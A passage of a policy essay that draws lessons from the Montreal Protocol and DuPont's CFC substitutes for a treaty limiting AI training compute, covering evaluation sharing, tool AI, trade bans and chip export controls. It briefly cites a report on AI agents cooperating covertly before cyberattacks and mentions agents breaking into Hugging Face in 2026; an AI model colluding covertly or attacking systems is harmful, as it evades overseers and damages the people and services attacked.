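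Everyone would also need to see the tests. The Ozone Trends Panel could correct the satellite record because it had the underlying data. By contrast, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but is not making it public. There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them and a published weapons test might teach someone to build a weapon. But neither Beijing nor Washington would accept a cut based on the other's scores if its own scientists could not check them. Testers from both countries would need to run the same tests on the same models, and to keep running them on older models so that scores from different years remain comparable.

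## Substitutes and the companies that made them

In 1989 the technology panel could tell governments that CFCs were replaceable because chemical companies were spending heavily to replace them. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed limits for over a decade. It accepted a cap in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs, although it did not yet have a finished substitute for their main uses. If the 1987 agreement to halve CFCs led to the research that made a phaseout affordable, a modest limit on computing power might do something similar for AI, provided AI companies had a harmless product to switch to.

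### DuPont's abandoned research

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont owned more than half of America's CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. After Molina and Rowland published their theory, the company funded research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and pledged to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat. Meanwhile, according to a campaign group's paper, *Du Pont*, the company's chairman was calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

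Shoppers and consumer brands began turning away from CFC sprays before Congress acted. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, other companies followed, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The lost sales left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. European governments rejected a ban, so their producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American manufacturers lost about a fifth of the world market.

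DuPont spent about $70 million on the search for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Edward Parson told Grist (2011) that any competent chemist could list the candidates, a couple of dozen molecules that resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen and have less chlorine or none. In 1979 DuPont reported that substitutes were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten more years of research. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but the threat of regulation faded after the Reagan administration took office, and DuPont and the other producers ended their research within about a year. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that substitutes could not compete while customers could still buy cheaper CFCs.

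### From a cap to a phaseout

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran atmospheric models using the growth in CFC production that the company now expected, and almost every scenario produced significant ozone loss. Management accepted their advice to hold output at its existing level, and in September the company publicly backed an international limit. A month later, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), DuPont said substitutes for the main CFCs could be sold in volume within five years, given appropriate incentives. The company had done almost no research on substitutes since 1980, so the drop in the estimate from ten years to five probably reflected the incentives more than any discovery.

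DuPont did not want to go much further than a cap. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Parson says American producers protested throughout the Montreal talks that they had never agreed to a 50 percent cut and that nobody had proved the alternatives would work. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont supported the finished treaty because it expected something stricter from Washington. Both accounts can be true, since a company can dislike a treaty and still prefer it to the law it would otherwise face.

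On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to three senators, rejecting their request that DuPont stop production. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. McFarland, the panel's only industry member, joined Steed in recommending that the company get out of CFCs, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would. A review in Multinational Monitor (1990) called the promise mostly a public relations ploy, since it had no timetable and depended on alternatives being available. But in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, an article from the same year, the company urged governments to ratify the Protocol faster and begin reviewing its limits immediately.

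Developing substitutes carried technical risk. Company officials said that week that substitutes for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Steed said a promising replacement for an electronics solvent had proved highly toxic to laboratory animals partway through a two-year test.

DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. DuPont and a dozen other producers shared the cost of toxicity testing while competing to reach the market first. The substitute they most wanted to sell was HFC-134a, a chlorine-free replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners. In 1988 the trade press did not expect commercial production before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of its British rival ICI.

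DuPont's public warnings took longer to change. The Cry Wolf Project, a database that campaigners compiled, quotes the company's January 1990 testimony that a phaseout by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991 DuPont chose 1996 as its date for ending CFC production, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. The parties to the Protocol also adopted a 1996 deadline in Copenhagen.

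### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it had followed the science. Its 1986 position statement said it had wanted regulators to wait because the theory predicted only gradual ozone losses, which left time for research. The Ozone Trends Panel removed that argument by measuring losses that had already happened. The dates are consistent with DuPont's explanation, but it leaves out the preparations the company had been making since 1986.

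Some people think DuPont feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer. CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986 (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*), so it had little reason to risk the rest of the company for them. Its old pledge would also have looked bad in court. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not count liability among the causes. They do show that the company cared about its reputation. Its vice-president for external affairs argued that if DuPont did not announce a phaseout, another producer would do it first and get the credit.

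The evidence for the profit motive is better. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Making them required complicated plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Customers would hardly notice the price, because the refrigerant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. DuPont only needed governments to take the cheaper CFCs off the market. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division in 1988 on the opportunity for "a billion-pound market".

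Parson says the key advances in substitutes came from early 1988 onwards, and he rejects the popular story that DuPont already had a secret breakthrough. European producers suspected one in 1986, and Dialogue Earth points out that DuPont had patented a way to make HFC-134a in 1980. The patent is weak evidence, since a company can know how to make a chemical without knowing whether it is safe, affordable or suitable for a car's air conditioner. Parson traces the story to a 1993 article in the journal *International Environmental Affairs*, which relied on interviews with ICI executives. Maxwell co-wrote an article on the British response in that journal the same year, but by 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe were reporting the breakthrough only as a European suspicion.

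Fear of American regulation best explains why DuPont moved in 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the settlement required a decision on domestic production by 1986. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the head of the industry's lobby group concluded that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. American producers had already lost ground to Europeans under the aerosol ban and did not want to be regulated alone again. Substitutes had offered potential profit in 1980 too, but DuPont gave up on them when the threat of regulation went away.

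### Patents before and after 1987

Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, measured how much research the treaty set off by searching American patents and scientific articles for the names of 14 chemicals that experts regarded as the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group came from a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which industry uses in similar ways but have no connection with ozone. Dugoua selected the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes. A general boom in chemical research would have raised both groups, so any extra growth among the substitutes is probably due to the treaty.

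As a check, Dugoua also treated the 14 substitutes as one chemical and compared it with a weighted mix of pollutants whose earlier record matched, a technique called synthetic control.

| | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Extra per substitute per year | 21 | 13 |
| Increase, counting each substitute separately | almost 400% | over 500% |
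| Increase, treating all 14 as one chemical | 135% | 177% |

The lower estimates are probably more accurate, because more than a third of the patents mention several substitutes and the first method counts those patents once for each substitute. Even by the lower estimates, research on substitutes more than doubled.

The monthly patent figures are also evidence against the idea that companies had secretly developed substitutes before the treaty. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed, before a rival could. Patenting instead rose gradually, and the treaty's effect became statistically significant in 1989. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and its American competitor Allied did file a few patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they had a head start. But 87 per cent of the companies that patented substitutes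 after 1987 had never done so before.

Dugoua concludes that each round of cuts forced companies to innovate, which made the next round cheaper and let governments agree in 1990 to targets that had been out of reach in 1987. The data support only part of this conclusion. The estimates cover the years when the parties adopted the London and Copenhagen schedules, and even the growth in 1989 came after DuPont had announced its phaseout, when many companies already expected CFCs to disappear. The study therefore shows that a binding treaty led to a lot of research while people expected it to tighten. The figures don't show how much a halving would have achieved if companies had believed it was permanent. A partial limit on AI that everyone expected to stay partial would give companies much less reason to look for alternatives.

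### Forecast and actual costs

In *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, Hammitt (2000) compared forecasts of the marginal cost of limiting CFCs (the cost of eliminating one more unit of a chemical) with estimates based on later market prices. Forecasts published in May 1986 were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics. Those published in August 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low.

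Hammitt's results support campaigners' common claim that industry always exaggerates the cost of regulation, but only for the period before the treaty. Estimates for other regulations show a similar but modest bias. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, found that officials had overestimated the total cost of 12 out of 25 regulations and underestimated 6. Some of the 12 cost less than estimated because they cut less pollution than planned, whereas developed countries all but eliminated CFCs.

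The ten case studies in the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* describe industries that gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had expected. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont to invent a new solvent. Their choice shows that the cheapest substitute for a restricted product may be one that its manufacturer does not sell, and it cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

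### The first substitutes needed limits too

DuPont planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, which destroy less ozone. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, might soon be unacceptable. Falkner says that industry and government officials largely ignored the warnings because they wanted a quick replacement. DuPont told Congress that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment in them. Congress voted for an eventual ban on HCFC-22 anyway, two years before the Copenhagen meeting.

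Governments took positions that matched their companies' products. DuPont had invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. In the early 1990s most European governments pressed for an early end to HCFCs and the United States resisted, nearly reversing their roles in the CFC talks.

HFCs were the next chemicals to be limited, because they warm the climate. When the United States decided to cut them by 85 per cent, the refrigeration industry's trade group supported the plan, and Courthouse News reported that makers of home refrigerators had almost finished switching away from them. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015, had by then invested hundreds of millions of dollars in newer refrigerants called HFOs. According to The Intercept (2018), its chief executive met the head of the EPA in 2017 to ask for help promoting HFOs and holding off rivals that were better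 for the environment. These companies supported limits on their old products once they had new ones to sell, but resisted limits on the new ones.

### Why AI innovation works against a limit

The ozone damage from CFCs was a side effect of their chlorine, which wasn't needed for cooling, so chemists could develop refrigerants that did the same job without that harm. But customers buy access to a frontier AI model for its capabilities, which are also the reason for wanting a limit on computing power.

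A more efficient training method is like HFC-134a in that it lets a company deliver the same product with less of the restricted input. If companies respond to a compute limit as chemical companies responded to the Montreal Protocol, they will develop many such methods, and each one will weaken the limit.

Some innovations would help a compute treaty, such as chips that can prove what they have computed or better ways to control a model. But companies have an immediate commercial reason to work on efficiency, whereas they would invest heavily in verification only if the law required it or customers would pay for it.

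### Candidates for a harmless AI product

Narrow AI does one kind of task. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took far less computing power to train than a frontier chatbot and has been very useful to biologists. Narrow systems are probably the closest thing to a safe substitute in the technical sense, though some could help people design weapons. They are a poor commercial replacement because each serves its own market, while a single general model can write software and draft contracts.

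Companies could instead keep selling the models they already have. They would lose nothing at first and would save the cost of training successors. But as algorithms improved, rivals could match a frozen frontier model for less money every year, and competition would drive down its price. DuPont expected a phaseout to turn a cheap commodity into an expensive speciality with few suppliers, but a ceiling on AI would tend to do the reverse. Existing models can also do harm, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

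The most developed proposal for a substitute is tool AI. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Under his proposal, companies could build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a brilliant medical research assistant that takes no action by itself, but not with all three. Aguirre would enforce this with hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and with strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from that liability.

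The liability rule would have part of the effect that the CFC limits had for DuPont, by making the dangerous product more expensive than the safe one. Businesses might also prefer a system that they can control and insure. But Aguirre recognises that companies are racing to automate human labour and capture a share of annual world output, which is about $100 trillion. The substitute would probably earn less, because a tool that assists a worker is worth less to its seller than a system that replaces the worker.

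It would also be harder to police. A laboratory can tell HFC-134a from CFC-12 in minutes, and customers can't convert one into the other. But a developer can make an AI tool more autonomous by connecting a general model to a browser and a program that keeps giving it the next step. Inspectors would have to examine how customers use each system as well as what the developer sold them.

Aguirre proposes building limits into AI chips, much like the security features in phones, which could offer chipmakers something closer to what HFCs offered DuPont. If a treaty required such chips in every large data centre, owners would have to replace their old ones, and the few companies able to make the new ones could charge more for them. The developers of frontier models would pay the higher prices. Nvidia might then support a treaty it would otherwise oppose, although a deep enough cut in the total number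 of chips would outweigh the benefit.

### What the leading companies want in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both now speak favourably of common rules, but they prefer different metrics. OpenAI has suggested perplexity. Anthropic considers perplexity easy to game and wants a lower FLOP threshold for the rules on large developers. Neither company has proposed a limit on computing power that falls over time.

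The table gives the likely commercial effects of the two kinds of limit under discussion. These are inferences from each company's position, not statements by the companies.

| Company | Ceiling on FLOP per training run | Ceiling on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loses its largest runs; keeps its post-training methods | Must stop its recent rapid gains; keeps its post-training methods |
| Anthropic | Gains on rivals if it really does train more efficiently | Loses most of that advantage |
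| Google | Gets less benefit from designing its own chips | Can still use its chips for post-training |
| DeepSeek | Loses little, as it is short of chips anyway | Has time to catch up with American rivals |
| Nvidia | Can still sell chips for many smaller runs | Can still sell chips for post-training |

Each company's preferred measure suits its own interests fairly well. Anthropic's criticism of perplexity may be correct, but the company would also do better under a limit on FLOP. DuPont's scientific case for international rules in 1986 was likewise sound, and it served the company's interests. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for alliances of "the green and the greedy", in which campaigners work with the companies that a rule would favour. Campaigners for an AI treaty could look for allies among efficient developers, makers of narrow AI and chipmakers that can build the required hardware.

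DuPont also had less to lose, since CFCs brought in 2.2 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn almost all their revenue from frontier models. Google is closer to DuPont's position because most of its revenue comes from advertising.

A cap on CFCs also affected customers differently than a cap on AI training would. DuPont and the other producers realised in 1986 that a freeze would lead to a phaseout, because growing businesses would not keep buying a product that might run short. A ceiling on training would not make existing models scarce, so customers would keep buying the best ones the law allowed, and developers would have no shrinking market to leave.

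Fear of stricter law at home would apply to AI much better. If Congress capped training by American companies while Chinese companies remained unrestricted, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have the same reason DuPont had in 1986 to ask for an international treaty. No American law yet limits how much computing power a developer may use for training, so they have not had to decide whether to seek a treaty.

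## Trade bans on countries that stay outside

American chemical companies wanted an international treaty because they did not want to face limits alone. A treaty that left out many countries would have left them with the same problem. Manufacturers could have moved their CFC plants to a country that had not signed and shipped the chemicals back, which economists call leakage. The members would then have lost an industry without protecting the ozone layer.

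Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties to guard against leakage. The restrictions also gave countries a reason to join. A limit on computing power would be open to leakage too, and several proposals for AI treaties would deny chips to countries that stay out.

### What Article 4 restricts

The treaty's 1987 text, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties by 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect.

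The negotiators restricted exports less strictly than imports. From 1993, Article 5 countries could not sell the chemicals to non-parties. Developed countries still could, but as the OECD explains, they could no longer subtract those sales when they calculated their consumption. A country with a consumption limit of 100 tonnes that made 110 and sold 10 to a non-party would have met its limit in 1992 but exceeded it in 1993. Exporters therefore had a reason to persuade their customers to join. The parties later replaced this rule with an export ban for all parties.

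Article 4 also restricted trade in goods that contain the chemicals. The parties had three years to draw up a list of these goods, which took effect in May 1992. The list covered vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and some ingredients of plastic foam. Parties that had not objected to the list had a year to stop importing these goods from non-parties. The parties never drew up lists for chemicals added later, because those chemicals were due to be phased out before an import ban could start.

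The last and much broader step would have been to restrict goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The 1987 text gave the parties five years to decide whether they could do this. In 1993 the technology panel reported that a laboratory could sometimes find traces of the chemicals, at great expense, but that a circuit board cleaned with a CFC solvent carried none. It concluded that the cost of testing greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties accepted this in a decision that UNEP's *Restrictions on trade with non-parties* lists as V/17. They asked the panel to keep the question under review but have never adopted the ban.

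Article 4 also requires parties to discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making and using the chemicals, and forbids them to offer new subsidies, credits or insurance for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt.

### Who counted as an outsider

Under paragraph 8, the parties could exempt a non-party from the bans if it had reported its data and they determined that it was fully complying with the control schedule.

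A party that has not accepted the limits on a chemical still counts as an outsider for that chemical, but this has not always been a strong reason to ratify amendments. By late 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment and 72 the Copenhagen Amendment. The last country to ratify these amendments did so in 2012, as Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022) note in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*. According to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, 50 parties had yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. The trade ban on HFCs does not start until 2033, so these parties have had little reason to hurry.

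The rules on entry into force dealt with the opposite risk, that a few countries would bind themselves while the rest carried on as before. Under Article 16, the treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, by countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Most of the market was therefore already covered by the treaty when the trade bans began.

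Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the treaty's trade rules, reports that they were meant to bring in as many countries as possible and to stop the industry from moving to countries outside the treaty. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. Some thought it was maximising membership, while others saw wider membership as a side effect of rules meant to keep the industry from moving. People drafting newer treaties have both aims in mind. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the talks on plastic pollution, covers ways to give outsiders a reason to join and to stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts.

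### Whether the bans were legal

A rule that lets a country buy refrigerators from members of the Montreal Protocol but not from non-members looks like a breach of trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, requires its members to treat one another's products equally and generally forbids import and export bans. Article XX allows exceptions, including for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", but a government that uses one must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail.

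The exemption for complying non-parties probably helps meet this test, because it makes a country's treatment depend on what it does about ozone. The OECD also counts the international consensus and the expert assessments in the bans' favour. No country brought a complaint, so no trade tribunal has decided the question. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside the Protocol, and none made or used much of the chemicals.

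Taiwan could not join because most governments did not recognise it as a state. In a memo on the problem, Ian Fletcher of Britain's trade department argued that a government's policy on CFCs was one of the "conditions" to be compared under Article XX. If Taiwan's policy fell short, parties could restrict trade with it on the same terms as with anyone else. But the Protocol required bans only against non-party states, so a government that restricted trade with Taiwan would be acting on its own authority.

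### Why each country's choice depends on the others

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and still demand a large change in behaviour. Most treaties manage one or two of these. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol managed all three, largely because of its trade bans.

Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and restraint by any one of them costs it 10 (c) and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 (b). If all of them hold back, each bears a cost of 10 and receives 100. But a government deciding alone compares its own benefit of 1 with its cost of 10, and stays out whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country acts sensibly but all end up worse off than if they had all held back.

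Now suppose that members refuse to trade certain goods with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.2 for each member, written as t. If n countries have already joined, joining pays for the next one when

b + t × n > c

which here means 1 + 0.2n > 10, or n > 45. Below 45 members, joining is a mistake and the treaty falls apart. Above 45, staying out is the mistake, and every new member makes it a bigger one. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same process in the market for refrigerants, which kept shrinking for outsiders until they had almost no choice but to join.

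The rule on entry into force helps a treaty get past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only when 67 of the 100 countries have ratified it, no country bears the cost of 10 while waiting for others to join, and the next country to join gains 4.4.

Outsiders may also profit from the members' restraint. If members close their CFC plants, a country outside can take over their customers, so staying out brings a gain, written as g, for each member. Joining then pays only when

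b + t × n > c + g × n

| Gain from staying out, per member (g) | Members needed before joining pays | Highest cost at which nobody leaves a treaty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 45 | 20.8 |
| 0.1 | more than 90 | 10.9 |
| 0.15 | more than 180, which is impossible | 5.95 |

A gain half the size of the trade loss moves the tipping point from 45 to 90, so a treaty that started with 67 members would stall. At 0.15, joining is never worthwhile. Article 4 made staying out more expensive through the loss of trade, and it reduced what outsiders gained from the members' restraint because they could not sell CFCs or refrigerators to members.

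The right-hand column matters for a treaty that is meant to tighten. With no gain from staying out, the cost of membership could double from 10 to 20 before any country did better by leaving. With a gain of 0.1, it could rise by less than a tenth. The trade bans probably made it easier to replace a halving with a phaseout, since a government that disliked the new schedule had no better option outside the treaty.

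Outsiders also have to believe that members will carry out the bans. Barrett thinks they did, because each ban protected the members from leakage. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, countries were supposed to penalise themselves. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, under a limit that it could negotiate first. Barrett says the Montreal restrictions never had to be imposed because the threat was enough. That slightly overstates the case, since the import ban was already law in 1990, when most developing countries were still outside. But few countries of any importance were still outside by the time the ban on products began.

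Barrett thinks trade threats can fail, because severe punishments are usually less credible and harsh restrictions in support of an unfair treaty might only start a trade war. Results from laboratory experiments are also mixed. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), tying cooperation on trade to cooperation on a shared problem helped or hurt depending on how the gains from the two compared. In an earlier experiment, *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2017), groups could choose between a game with a tipping point and a prisoner's dilemma. Many kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma, although the groups that switched did better. The dilemma offered a higher reward if everybody cooperated, but few groups could sustain that cooperation.

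### Why countries actually joined

The United States, the biggest consumer of CFCs, did not need a trade ban to persuade it to join the Protocol. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the country would have gained by making the Protocol's cuts alone. Official estimates put the cost to the United States at $21 billion in 1985 dollars, and the benefit at about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted and $3.6 trillion if others complied as well. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The analysts gave unusual weight to Americans not yet born, but the benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so less generous assumptions would probably still have favored the cuts. By contrast, prominent estimates for the Kyoto Protocol suggested that the United States would lose even if every country complied, and it refused to ratify.

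In the terms of the example, b was greater than c for the United States, so the prisoner's dilemma did not apply. Sunstein cites a 1997 paper by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, which likewise treats countries' early cuts in CFCs as voluntary and self-interested. If they are right, the 1987 treaty partly formalized cuts that rich countries were already willing to make. Trade bans can still be useful in that case, because a country that gains from acting alone gains more if others follow, and its companies still object to competitors in countries that don't.

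South Korea is the best evidence that the bans worked. Its factories made 36 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. It could probably have become self-sufficient, so losing imported CFCs would not have hurt it for long. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

Financial help is unlikely to have decided South Korea's choice to join, because the expected cost of adapting was much higher than the help on offer, and the country later agreed not to draw on the treaty's fund. The OECD does list other motives, including public concern about ozone, technical help, and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs anyway. Much of the threat to Korean electronics came from the clause on goods made with CFCs, which the parties found unworkable a year after South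 Korea joined. A threat that they could not have carried out may therefore have helped to bring in an important producer.

Taiwan had no vote in the treaty and could not draw on its fund, yet it ended its use of CFCs in 1996, on the developed countries' schedule. Like South Korea, it depended on exports. Chinese refrigerator makers faced the same pressure from foreign customers. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 per cent between 1988 and 1991, while companies that had switched to CFC-free models sold more abroad. Article 4's ban on trade in refrigerators had not yet started, so the pressure came from foreign buyers and their governments. It helped persuade China to bring its phaseout forward by five years.

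The bans did much less to persuade countries with large markets of their own to join. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, could have made and used CFCs without foreign customers, and they refused to join until richer countries agreed to help pay. The OECD concludes that the fund persuaded both to join, and that the shrinking market outside the protocol then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country.

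Economists have tried to measure how one country's ratification affects the next. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation* (Wagner, 2016) models a treaty as a game in which governments decide in every period whether to join, while the benefit of membership gradually rises. If members' actions make joining more attractive (t is larger than g), countries speed one another up. If those actions benefit outsiders more (t is smaller than g), each new member gives the rest a reason to wait. Wagner estimates the direction and size of the effect from the dates when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. These dates are weaker evidence of why countries ratified, because the market outside the treaty was shrinking in the same years that money became available and substitutes got cheaper.

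Some governments have since tied the Protocol to wider trade deals. Abman and colleagues count 44 regional trade agreements with provisions on ozone. They find that signing an ordinary trade agreement led countries to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets, mostly because they beat those targets by less, and that ozone provisions offset the increase. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) also reports that countries opening up to trade ratified the Protocol's amendments faster. This is only a correlation, and governments that welcome trade agreements may be quicker to join treaties of all kinds.

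Brack concludes that the trade rules significantly helped the treaty attract members, which seems right for mid-sized exporters. But the rules did not start the treaty, and they could not bring in the largest developing countries by themselves.

### Chips as leverage

The same tool could be much stronger for AI, because AI chips come from a handful of companies and are far harder to make than CFCs. According to notes to the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. MIRI's technical governance team says that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. South Korea might have been able to replace its CFC supply in a few years, but a country shut out of the AI chip supply chain could not replace it that quickly.

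Inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone processors, because AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A chip's useful life is only a few years, so a country that could not buy new ones would gradually lose its computing power.

Article VI of MIRI's draft uses this leverage by allowing parties to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but not to non-parties. Sales of chips between parties would normally go through, but sales of equipment would face closer scrutiny because a country might join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. Non-parties could still rent computing power in member countries, where monitors could check how they used it and members could cut off their access if necessary.

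MIRI's proposal would also reward members with access to shared clusters for approved uses of AI, and help poorer members pay for monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from outside, partly because foreign companies with no safety costs could undercut domestic ones. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs from non-parties.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for enforcing agreed safety standards. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. The import rule would run into the problem that made the last step of Article 4 unworkable, because nobody can tell by inspecting a car or a bank loan which country's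 AI helped to produce it. A ban on chip exports is much more practical.

Neither plan can easily copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply. A country outside the Protocol could show compliance by submitting its production and trade figures. A country that wanted chips without joining an AI treaty would have to let inspectors into its data centres, which is most of what joining involves.

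### American chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its rival China, and officials generally refuse them. The system, described in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026), also covers many products made abroad with American technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need American permission to sell to a Chinese buyer.

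A further American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such data centres to reach Nvidia chips they could not import. MIRI's draft would let an outsider keep renting chips as long as monitors could watch, whereas the American rule depends on who the customer is.

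The loss to Chinese companies is considerable. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes unnamed sources at the developer Moonshot, who expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. A treaty that could threaten the same loss would give countries a strong reason to join.

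But these controls give China no reason to accept a limit on AI, because Washington has not offered to lift them in return. China loses the chips whether it races ahead or holds back, and in the example, t counts only if joining ends the loss. Article 4, by contrast, kept the market open to any country that accepted the limits, even if it had not signed. The chip controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the threat in any later treaty.

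Washington could make the controls more like Article 4 by offering chips for monitored data centres in countries that accept a ceiling. But it would give up part of the technological lead that the controls protect, and Beijing would have to trust the next president to honour the deal. Washington could send the chips in batches as inspections went well, to limit how much each side had to trust the other at any one time.

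Such an offer might also be easier to defend in law. China complained to the World Trade Organization about the controls in December 2022, and the case has not reached a panel. The United States relies on the GATT's national security exception. Jaffe finds the legality of the controls a surprisingly close call, because no tribunal has properly settled how trade law applies to them. A rule that supplied any country that accepted the same limits could also be defended, as Article 4 was, on the ground that it treats countries according to their conduct.

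### What staying out of an AI treaty is worth

Most countries would lose much more in trade than they could gain by staying out, because they can't make AI chips and, without chips, can't take advantage of other countries' restraint. If the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries joined, MIRI's expectation that others would follow seems reasonable. But it is unclear whether trade bans could bring in the United States and China.

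China's own chips would mainly reduce its loss from a trade ban. Its companies are trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain, and MIRI describes their progress as slow. But their chips wouldn't need to match Nvidia's, because better algorithms would let a country with far fewer chips catch up within a few years with members held to a fixed limit. MIRI expects that a state short of chips would need many years to overcome the members' advantage. That may be right for a small country, but China would start with many more chips and researchers.

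Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also give countries more reason to stay out. An outsider could copy members' best published model and keep training it while members paused their own training. Refusing to sell the outsider AI services would then achieve little. But it would still need chips to train the model further or serve millions of customers, so a ban on chip exports would keep much of its effect. Many of the strongest open models come from China, so if China joined, outsiders would lose much of the supply of new ones.

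The military value of AI is a far bigger obstacle. A country that kept making CFCs after everyone else had stopped could hope to sell more refrigerators, but one that kept developing frontier AI might gain a lead in cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons design, and the lead would grow with every rival that held back. A government that expected this lead to be decisive would accept a heavy loss of trade to get it.

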